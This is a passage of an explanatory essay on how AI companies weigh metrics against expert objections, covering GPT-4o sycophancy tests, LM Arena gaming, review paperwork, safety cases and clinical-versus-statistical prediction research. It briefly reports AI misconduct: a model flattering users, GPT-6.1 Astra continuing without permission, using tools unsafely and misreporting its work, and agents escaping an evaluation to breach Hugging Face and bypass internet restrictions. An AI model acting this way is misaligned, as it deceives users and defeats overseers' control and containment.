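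There is good evidence that OpenAI kept its promise about tests. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes GPT-5's *system card* (a developer's published report on an AI model's tests, risks and safeguards). On offline evaluations of sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The A/B measurement is the more important improvement because it checked answers for flattery instead of relying on whether people liked them. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* announced new evaluations that included users' emotional reliance on the chatbot.

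It is less clear how bad a result has to be to stop a launch. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI reported that both versions of the model did slightly worse than a predecessor on its offline test of emotional reliance. One version also did slightly worse on mental health, although early measurements with real users suggested a possible improvement. OpenAI released the model and said it would continue to investigate its performance on mental health. The release was consistent with OpenAI's promise to consider such problems, which did not require it to block every model with a small decline. But a test is only part of the remedy, because someone still has to decide how its results should affect the launch schedule.

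The expert testers' place in the organisation also changed. Ammon News' *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, describes how OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers, into the larger group that refines its models. The move could let the team influence a model earlier, but it could also make objecting harder, because its members would report to the same manager as the people whose work they were criticising.

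Users' approval remained important to the company. In October 2025, after some users complained that GPT-5 was colder, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with people. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. Tangermann took this to mean chasing engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy, but the phrase could equally mean using the signals more carefully.

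In passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, the Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) also reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on millions of daily comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but they were popular, so engineers kept using the method. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

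OpenAI has also acted against the wishes of some users. It announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, although some people had become deeply attached to it. The decision had little effect on usage, since only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose that model each day, according to Fortune (2026).

### Facebook's data scientists had numbers too

Many of the people OpenAI hired as it grew came from technology companies that compete for users' attention. Experts at one of the largest, Facebook, had earlier warned the company about a measure of user behaviour.

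In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions", hoping that people would talk to friends more and scroll passively less. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described internal documents about the change in the Wall Street Journal in September 2021. A like earned one point, a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, but angry arguments also produce many comments. The company's data scientists found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and they proposed to stop boosting posts that the system predicted people would reshare widely.

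Facebook did this for political and health content. When staff proposed going further in 2020, a manager reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would not accept a change that materially reduced the score. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, told the Wall Street Journal that people will find some way to exploit any such optimisation, and that Facebook tries to detect and limit this.

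Unlike OpenAI's testers, who had only an impression to offer, Facebook's data scientists had measurements, but they still could not get the broader change adopted. Backing an objection with numbers may not be enough if the company is unwilling to lower another metric. It is less clear how far any manager's pay depended on the score.

### Picking the version that wins the vote

Altman's December memo also said that OpenAI "should be at the top of things like LM Arena". This website, long known as Chatbot Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. A model gets more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Because visitors ask new questions every day, developers can't simply train a model on the answers, as they could with a fixed exam. But the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer,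 and Schulman thought this arrangement encourages sycophancy.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million Arena contests involving 243 models and found that the Arena let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

Choosing the best of many scores makes a model look better even if every version is equally good. Suppose chance typically moves each version's score about 10 points up or down (normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10).

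| Equally good versions tested | Average amount by which the best score is too high |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of Meta's advantage. A fresh set of votes would remove the luck, but real versions differ, and the winner would still have whatever qualities voters happen to like. A company with many votes to learn from can also train for those qualities. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

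Many of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the Arena. They disclosed this and acknowledged that the problems may have developed gradually as the Arena's organisers made concessions to large companies. The organisers disputed some of the findings.

An Arena ranking may not apply to the model that the public receives, as happened with Llama 4. Meta entered an experimental version of its Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which came second. The public version came 32nd, according to the technology site remio. Meta had mentioned the tuning in its launch material, but the Arena's organisers said it should have made this clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, a Meta vice president, attributed the gap between Meta's benchmark results and those of outside testers to differences between cloud services, as Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama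 4 Benchmarks* reports.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave the Financial Times a different explanation. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, adding that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). LeCun was not a direct or neutral witness, since he had little to do with Llama 4 and was leaving after a dispute about Meta's direction, but his description matches what happened on the Arena. Al-Dahle had given his explanation months earlier, and it does not address LeCun's claim.

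The Llama 4 case looks more like gaming a benchmark than letting one displace expert judgement. Meta released a different version from the one that ranked second, so the ranking did not decide which model it shipped, and no one has described Meta overruling expert testers. The ranking could instead mislead outsiders who used it to choose a model.

LeCun said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. The team therefore suffered for how it had presented its results. It is not known whether anyone stood to earn a bonus for a high ranking. Even without bonuses, a company can have strong reasons to want a high ranking, because customers and journalists follow the leaderboard.

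### When the tests stopped a launch

In September 2026 OpenAI called off the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complicated tasks in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, after internal tests showed that it had become worse at staying within its instructions. The model had improved at what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before it has finished a difficult task. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes continued without asking the user's permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had done.

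OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model's improvement at finishing tasks and its safety problems are probably connected, because a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask. A company that measured only how many tasks the model finished would have seen an improvement.

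Here the test results supported the objection, because OpenAI could compare the model with its predecessor and show that it had become worse. A tester who only felt that the model was too pushy would have been in the same position as the testers of GPT-4o. The company also knew what to look for, because it had spent months investigating agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

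Those incidents make it hard to say whether OpenAI had become generally better at listening to objections. A few days before its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra became public, it had halted other work with its most capable models because an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access. That agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but another failure so soon afterwards would have been very damaging. Without those incidents, OpenAI might have released the same model. News reports give neither the test scores nor the threshold for passing, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. They also don't cover whether anyone lost a bonus because the model was shelved, or would have been rewarded for launching it on time.

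The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise in 2025 to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. The promise also covered launches where the metrics were good but experts were uneasy, as with GPT-4o. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has held back a model on those grounds.

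## Do safety and ethics reviews in AI companies become form-filling?

The public sometimes hears about a shelved model, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, but most reviews inside AI companies stay private. Reviewers check for bias, privacy problems and dangerous abilities, and write up their findings for managers to consult before a launch. Some staff now earn credit for the write-up, so there is an obvious risk that reviews become form-filling. Researchers have good evidence that practitioners worry about this, weaker evidence of how often it happens, and very little evidence from the laboratories that build the most capable models.

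### What 161 studies found

The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who do "responsible AI" work in companies, on concerns such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The reviewers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and followed citations until they found no new studies. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025, and the reviewers read them all without using generative AI.

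Of these studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three observed people in their workplaces, and two ran controlled experiments. The review is therefore much better evidence of what practitioners think of their companies' reviews than of whether those reviews prevented any harm. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, so they know the field well but may share its assumptions.

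In studies published up to 2022, companies often had no documentation of their safety and ethics work, and the people who wrote any usually did so on their own initiative. This caused practical problems, such as results that were hard to interpret because colleagues had not recorded how they chose a metric. Testing for bias was also haphazard. Some developers discovered biases "by happenstance", and some employers told staff to concentrate on avoiding public calamities.

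More recent studies describe a more regular system, in which designated staff record what a model is for, where its data came from and how it performs for different groups of people. Some companies also keep databases of failures that users have reported. Deng and colleagues reasonably count this as progress, because engineers who join a project can question its earlier tests only if someone wrote them down.

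### Credit for the document, little time for the review

Some employers now judge practitioners partly on whether they produce good documentation, making it a key performance indicator. Deng and colleagues think this encourages people to keep up a laborious task. The two studies they cite, one about using domain experts to correct unrepresentative data and the other about how people learn responsible AI at work, are enough to establish that such indicators exist, but not how common they are or whether they improve the documents. Employers also have to decide what counts as good documentation, and it is much easier to check that a document is finished than to judge whether it is good.

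Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into "check-the-box" exercises, and they mostly blamed a lack of time and staff. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Reviewers often have to work to a timetable that a product team has already set. In studies published in 2024 and 2025, some reviewers said this had limited them to surface-level checks for bias when they could have investigated further. The American army officers had a similar problem, with more compulsory training than days to do it in.

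More time would not solve every problem. A reviewed study by Balayn and colleagues found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding what each meant, then used the ones they had picked to justify the model. If a biased model has a 10% chance of passing any one metric, and a toolkit contains 20 metrics with independent results, the model has an 88% chance of passing at least one. Real fairness metrics overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a reviewer who can choose among many results can often find a reassuring one.

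Two older interview studies help to explain why people would settle for this. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners, who commonly described unclear accountability, misaligned incentives and companies that acted only under outside pressure. One recommendation from a workshop where the researchers presented their early findings was to let people at different levels of a company veto a project. A veto would oblige managers to respond to an objection instead of filing a completed form and carrying on.

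Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied employees who championed ethics work inside technology companies. They found that promotions depended on meeting launch deadlines and improving metrics, so investigating a concern that might stall a product put an employee's career at risk. Even people who agreed to take part were nervous about being recorded or quoted, especially if they still worked in the industry. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly linking rewards to unspoken objections, but the companies were rewarding launches and metrics, not paperwork.

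Malone-Gawu's doctoral study *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025) reports much the same from nine practitioners, who often had to justify spending time on fairness to colleagues concerned with deadlines, budgets and performance metrics. Nine accounts are too few to show how widespread the problem is, but it had evidently not disappeared.

### When a form helps someone object

A form can also make it easier for staff to object. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners to design a fairness checklist. They warned that people may misuse a checklist that does not meet their needs, but found that a checklist could strengthen the position of someone already arguing for fairness. An engineer who asks for another week to test a model on older users may sound fussy, but if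 the company's checklist requires that test, her manager has to justify skipping it.

Whether a review becomes form-filling depends largely on whether its questions suit the product. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that general-purpose checklists can be too far removed from a particular system to be usable. According to the 161-study review, practitioners in that research rewrote items and fitted them into their existing tools, a clear change from earlier years, when few people used such checklists in their daily work. Rewriting the questions requires someone to think about them, but it also lets a team remove the awkward ones.

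Many forms have no place for the most basic objection, that the company should not build the system. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed 28 practitioners, most of whom said their organisations had no formal process for deciding whether to build an AI system. They also quote earlier research finding that most toolkits "assume that the decision to develop a particular AI system has already been made". A reviewer using such a toolkit can list a system's risks and suggest ways to reduce them, but nothing prompts her to recommend stopping.

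The respondents described five systems that they thought their organisations should have stopped developing but didn't. One was a tool for extracting details from leases, which seems to have gone ahead because the client wanted AI, even though the respondent had warned them that the model might make things up. The respondents classified none of the five objections as even partly ethical. Paperwork is therefore only one way an objection can fail. The survey recruited volunteers through professional networks, so it can't show how often objections fail in any of these ways.

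### How frontier laboratories turn judgements into documents

Most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study "frontier AI labs", among which they name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and suggest that the labs' speed and the high stakes may create different problems. These labs also rely on kinds of documents that the earlier research barely covers.

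A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a company has said it will require stronger safeguards. It replaces an open question, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, with the narrower question of whether the model has reached a described level. Someone still has to write the description, choose the tests, decide what to do about a borderline result, and decide how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed. A model that fails a task may lack the ability or may only need better instructions or software tools, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability unless the testers tried hard to get a high one.

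The company then reports the results in a system card, choosing which tests to include and how to describe them. Even a candid card leaves room for discretion. Readers of the GPT-5.1 card could see that the model scored slightly worse on emotional reliance, but they could not tell from the score alone whether the decline was acceptable.

An AI safety case has to explain why the evidence supports a particular decision. The people who write it choose the assumptions, and whoever approves it decides how much doubt to tolerate. If the case assumes that a model can't recognise when it is being tested, for example, the whole argument may depend on that assumption. Writing the assumption down at least gives a sceptical colleague something specific to challenge.

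### What sixteen employees told Anthropic

One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored so highly on most of the automated tests for this ability that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule it out. In the model's system card, Anthropic said it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools and supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

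The company turned to people's judgement when its metrics stopped being informative, which is the opposite of displacement. Researchers who work with a model can notice that it loses track of a long project or misunderstands what matters to the team, even if it does well on short tasks.

The survey then turned their judgement back into a number, zero out of 16, which is less conclusive than it looks. If 17% of the relevant staff had thought the model could qualify, a random sample of 16 would still have missed all of them about one time in 20. That chance could be higher if the company chose whom to ask.

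The zero also came after Anthropic went back to the employees whose first answers suggested that the model might qualify. They explained that they had been thinking of an easier or different standard, or they became more doubtful on reflection. Checking a surprising answer is sensible, particularly when the question is this complicated. But if a company checks only the answers that would trigger stronger safeguards, the number of those answers can only fall, because an employee who said no with too demanding a standard in mind never gets the chance to correct herself.

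The follow-up also means the answers weren't anonymous to whoever ran the survey. An employee might find it easier to revise an inconvenient answer than to defend it to a colleague. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic felt this pressure, and the company disclosed the follow-up itself. A fairer procedure would put the same clarifying questions to some of the people who had said no.

### A safety case before training continues

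In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before training runs could continue. Under such a rule, the people who want to continue a run have to argue that it is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to argue that the Challenger launch was unsafe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same approach to releasing models in stages. Each stage would require positive evidence of safety, and someone other than the people who want to ship would have the power to stop a release.

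The rule could still produce safety cases with little substance. A paused training run leaves expensive computers idle, so everyone involved would have a reason to want the safety case finished quickly. The people writing it would also be prone to the confirmation bias that Nancy Leveson warned about, and a reviewer could sign it without reading it, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft.

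Before a run starts, a company could decide who may reject a safety case, what new behaviour would require another one, and whether the run stays paused while people disagree. If it waited until the run was paused and the computers were idle, pressure to keep to the schedule would influence these decisions more.

This proposal has no track record, so nobody can yet say whether it would stop a dangerous training run. The most useful evidence would be how often reviewers reject or send back a safety case, and what they found when they did. If they approve every safety case, the training runs may all have been safe, or the reviewers may be unable to recognise a dangerous one.

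### How much of the case against the laboratories comes from inside them

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI laboratories already show signs of the normalisation of deviance, the process by which NASA came to accept damaged seals. They find four mechanisms behind the Challenger accident, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and look for them in AI companies. In their view, a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. Their evidence varies considerably between mechanisms.

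| Claim about AI laboratories | Main support offered |
|---|---|
| Competition puts the burden of proof on people who urge caution | General and theoretical writing about AI races, and a comparison with NASA |
| Each release without a disaster makes the next seem safer | Research on the limits of benchmarks, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident |
| Warnings from safety staff may not affect decisions | Public statements by people who left |
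| Companies write and enforce their own safety rules | The companies' published policies and outside analyses of them |

The claim about self-regulation has the firmest basis, because anyone can read the policies. The claim about the burden of proof has the weakest basis, though it is the most relevant to suppressed objections. Barkett and colleagues call the shift "structurally identical" to what happened at NASA, but the works they cite include Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a 2016 theoretical model of an AI race, which are too old to show how today's laboratories decide whether to release a model. They also suggest that companies may record the findings of red teams (people who try to make a model misbehave) without letting those findings change the outcome, and for this they cite two technical papers from 2022 about red-teaming methods.

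Former employees have given first-hand evidence. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 and said the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and William Saunders later testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Their accounts deserve weight, partly because it is risky to criticise a powerful former employer. But all three worked at the same company, and employees whose objections succeeded would have had less reason to resign or speak publicly. The three also complained mainly about the company's priorities, rather than about paperwork replacing judgement.

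The Hugging Face report also came from inside OpenAI. It shows that the company's containment failed, but it doesn't show that earlier successes had made anyone complacent or that anyone had foreseen the escape and kept quiet.

Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", and that departures and revised safety policies could equally come from organisations learning under difficult conditions. Their three historical cases all ended badly, so the cases show how drift can work but not how often it leads to disaster. They also concede that AI developers discuss these dangers much more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

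Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish learning from drift. A company that is learning should revise its safety policy after discovering something new about its models, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. Under drift, revisions should tend to follow competitors' releases and make the wording more permissive. Barkett and colleagues have not yet tested this, but researchers could do so now because the old versions of the policies are public. The timing of a single revision would prove little, since a company may loosen a rule for a good reason in the same month that a rival launches a model.

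There is almost no direct evidence that rewarding paperwork suppresses objections in AI laboratories. None of this research compares laboratory staff who earn credit for completing safety documents with staff who do not, or examines a case in which someone withheld an objection because a form was already complete. Paperwork had little to do with the best-documented case of a laboratory overruling uneasy experts, the release of GPT-4o's sycophantic update. The suspicion is based on evidence from other AI companies, on how people behave in other hazardous industries, and on the laboratories' obvious reasons to finish a review quickly.

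### Audits from 2028

Illinois will require AI developers to undergo audits from 2028. Because auditors will want to see safety documents, the requirement gives companies another reason to produce them, whether or not anyone has done the underlying work.

Deng and colleagues warn that regulation can lead to *symbolic compliance*, in which a company sets up committees and procedures that satisfy the law but leave its practices unchanged. They cite the legal scholar Lauren Edelman, who studied how American employers responded to ambiguous anti-discrimination law. Because the law was unclear, employers created formal procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence that employers were taking care. Ari Waldman later observed something similar in how companies handle privacy.

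Research on privacy gives one reason for the law not to spell out exactly what a company must do. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whose work Rakova and colleagues discuss, found that ambiguity could make companies rely more on their own privacy professionals, who gained autonomy and power as a result. A vague duty may therefore strengthen expert judgement where the experts already have some standing, but encourage empty procedures where they have none. An exhaustive list of requirements is easier to audit but also easier to satisfy by ticking boxes.

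Deng and colleagues favour asking companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they identified. An auditor who follows that advice has a reasonable chance of exposing a report with no real work behind it. She could compare a safety report with the test dates, or ask what changed because of a reviewer's warning. For a staff survey, she could ask for everyone's original answers and find out whom the company contacted again. If she checks only that the report exists and has the right signatures, the audit becomes form-filling too.

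## When should the numbers outweigh the expert?

An auditor who asks what changed because of a reviewer's warning assumes that the warning deserved attention, and many don't. Roger Boisjoly's warning about the Challenger O-rings is famous because he was right, but needless launch delays rarely lead to inquiries, so mistaken warnings are easily overlooked. Psychologists have avoided this bias by comparing experts with simple formulas over large numbers of ordinary cases, and the experts have done surprisingly badly.

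### Formulas against clinicians

One of the earliest comparisons of a numerical score with expert judgement was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner who came before the Illinois Parole Board, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each prisoner by counting the favourable facts. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, describes how this score compared with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists.

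| | Correct about men expected to keep parole | Correct about men expected to violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's count | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also call a man uncertain, while the count gave a prediction for everybody.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, for outcomes as different as academic success and violence. Kahneman and Klein add in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had.

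Later evidence supported him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63 (46%) and the clinician in 8 (6%), while the other 65 (48%) showed no real difference. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The shares depend somewhat on the method of analysis, but clinicians were clearly ahead in at most 16% of studies. A second review, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), found that 52% of 48 predictions favoured the formula and 10% the clinician.

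Ties between a formula and an expert also favour the formula, because it is usually cheaper and anyone can check the calculation. Kahneman and Klein give the example of personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers. They think the decisions are now faster, cheaper and less affected by an applicant's race or sex.

Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to each part of the test, and used those weights to make predictions about new patients. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although they only applied each clinician's own weights the same way every time.

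A forecaster who judges identical cases differently loses accuracy, even if her forecasts are right on average. Suppose 100 patients have identical test results and 30 of them will relapse. Her penalty for each patient is the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a relapse and 0 otherwise. If she forecasts 30% for everyone, her average penalty is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If her mood leads her to forecast 10% for half of them and 50% for the rest, her forecasts still average 30%, but her average penalty rises to 0.25.

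Robyn Dawes argued in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* that even formulas that weight every factor equally, as Burgess's did, predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition.

### What a fair comparison needs

Meehl's comparisons of formulas with experts require a question with a few possible answers, such as whether a man will violate parole, and an outcome that somebody later records. They also require many similar cases, and the formula and the expert should have the same information in a form that a clerk or computer can process. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions.

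Recht argues that these conditions nearly guarantee the result. If judges score predictions by average accuracy, and the future resembles the past, the best prediction for any group of cases with identical data depends only on how often the outcome has occurred in that group. That rate is a statistic, so a careful statistician should be hard to beat. Recht calls the contest "rigged" but does not dispute the findings.

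An expert can still be right to overrule the numbers if she knows something that is missing from the data. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90%. The test engineer at the battery company thinks her case is similar, because the count of passed tests leaves out the warm cell.

Clinicians often say that a case is different, and Meehl argued that somebody should check how often they are right. If a clinician does worse than the formula on those cases, he wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore him". This demand is fair, and it applies to engineers as much as to psychiatrists. The clinicians who had extra information in Meehl's studies must have believed that some of it mattered.

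But the same demand applies to the metric. Researchers had checked the formulas in these studies against what happened to people, whereas nobody at the battery company has checked how well forty passed tests predict a pack's behaviour on a ward. Many of the proxy metrics that organisations use have never been checked this way, and the evidence for Meehl's formulas doesn't support those metrics. A company could also validate a metric and then spoil it by making it a target, because engineers can split their pull requests to score higher. Burgess's prisoners could not raise their scores this way, since they could not change their age or their offence.

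Even a good formula needs updating. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the people they describe keep changing, while some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop being accurate.

### When a hunch deserves trust

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. Gary Klein, by contrast, had studied fire commanders, who often thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and were right. The two men expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly didn't.

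"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) concludes that an expert's hunch deserves trust under two conditions. Her surroundings must be regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen next. She must also have had the chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. When researchers questioned them about particular cases, the nurses identified several signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

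Experts who forecast political events years ahead do not meet the first condition, and they have done no better than people who simply read newspapers. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could spot patients who were about to develop typhoid, but he examined their tongues without washing his hands and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether her judgement is reliable, because a practised hunch and a lucky guess feel the same to her. A manager should instead ask how many similar cases she has seen and how soon she learned the outcome of each.

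Kahneman and Klein point out that most of the studies in Meehl's evidence dealt with noisy problems where all the clues were weak. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. No study found clinicians missing a strong, obvious clue that a formula used, so we can infer little from the results about a mechanic who hears a bearing fail.

### A rare failure in a new design

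The battery pack does badly on both tests. Kahneman and Klein say a formula is worth building only if, among other things, there is a body of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome and conditions that are unlikely to change. A new design has no similar cases yet, and its makers may wait years for the first failure.

The passed tests can't fill this gap. Even if they had been forty packs that all passed the same realistic trial, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To be equally confident that fewer than one pack in a thousand will fail, the company would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

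The engineer's intuition has the same weakness. She has never seen this design fail after a winter in an unheated storeroom, so she has had no chance to learn the warning signs. Kahneman and Klein give a similar example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding, a situation none of them could have practised. NASA's engineers were in much the same position when they examined the foam strike on Columbia.

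Her hunch still has value. Kahneman and Klein observe that professionals are often skilled at one part of a job and not at another, and that noticing when a case is abnormal is itself a mark of expertise. The engineer may have watched hundreds of packs go through vibration runs and seen the results within the hour. She could then be very good at recognising a cell that is behaving oddly but quite bad at estimating the chance of a fire. If so, her manager should treat the warm cell as a serious reason to investigate, but give much less weight to any estimate she makes of the probability of a fire. Her request for three weeks fits this well, because she wants the time to investigate.

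Some experts, like the testers who thought OpenAI's update felt slightly off, get the practice by trying one version after another. They could learn which of their doubts to trust if someone told them afterwards which had proved justified.

### A bonus that worked

Unlike designing a new battery, fitting windscreens is repetitive, and most mistakes soon show up as broken glass. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) studied Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, which moved its fitters from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. Fitters earned about $20 for each piece of glass they installed, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour.

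Output per worker rose by 36% after allowing for the month and year. Part of the rise came from changes in the workforce, since piece rates attract and keep fast workers. For the same fitter, output rose by 20% and pay by about 10%. Lazear put the overall rise at 44% when he published the study in 2000. New managers had also taken over before the change, but they are unlikely to explain all of the rise, because the company switched its fitters at different times and Lazear could compare fitters on the old and new pay systems in the same month.

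Given the multitask problem, one would expect careless fitting. Safelite responded by tracing each faulty windscreen to the fitter who had installed it. He had to pay for the new glass and refit it in his own time before he could take another paid job. Under a second method, a randomly chosen fitter from the same shop did the repair without pay. Everyone knew whose mistake it was, and colleagues soon complained to a fitter who caused them too much unpaid work.

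So the reward worked where the company could both count the output and see its quality. A bonus is safer when faults appear quickly and can be traced to their source, and experts need the same conditions to develop sound hunches. Mistakes in checking a new design are slow to appear and hard to trace, so the task is poorly suited to a bonus and good judgement is hard to learn from it. Lazear thought piece rates might not suit managerial and professional jobs as well.

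Al-Ubaydli and colleagues give another reason not to generalise from studies like Lazear's. Researchers can look for a fall in quality only at firms that record quality, and managers at those firms can usually see the records too. These studies may therefore come disproportionately from workplaces where quality was already safe.

Some kinds of quality are easier to protect than others. A firm can trace a boiler that breaks down again more easily than a technician's impatience with a customer. In *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, Hejazi, Silverman and Perekoppi studied technicians who visit homes for a large energy-related services company. Those on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied.

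### The price of a false alarm

Suppose a company makes 100 releases and 5 of them have a serious fault. An expert reviews them all. She flags 80% of the faulty releases and, by mistake, 10% of the sound ones. On average, the results look like this:

| | She flags it | She does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sound | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

A release the expert has flagged is about six times as likely to be faulty as one chosen at random (30% against 5%), even though only 4 of her 13.5 flags are right. A manager who has seen the other 9.5 may well conclude that she raises too many false alarms.

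Whether to stop for her flags depends on what a delay costs and what a fault costs. Let each delay cost $100,000, and assume for now that a delay always uncovers the fault. The total cost over the 100 releases is then:

| Policy | If a fault costs $1 million | If a fault costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship everything | $5.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Delay only what she flags | $2.35 million | $1.55 million |
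| Delay everything | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |

Listening to an expert who is wrong seven times in ten saves the company more than half its losses when the fault is the expensive one. For the cheap fault, the company would do better to ship and fix the faults later.

A flag justifies a delay if a fault costs more than about 3.4 times as much as the delay (13.5 ÷ 4). If the extra time would uncover only half the faults, this break-even point doubles to 6.75. A fire in a ventilator battery easily justifies a delay in either case, but a misaligned button in an app probably doesn't.

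By the same arithmetic, a manager who stops only when he is 95% sure of a fault treats a delay as almost as bad as the fault. That is hard to defend when, as with Challenger, the choice is between waiting until the afternoon and risking seven lives.

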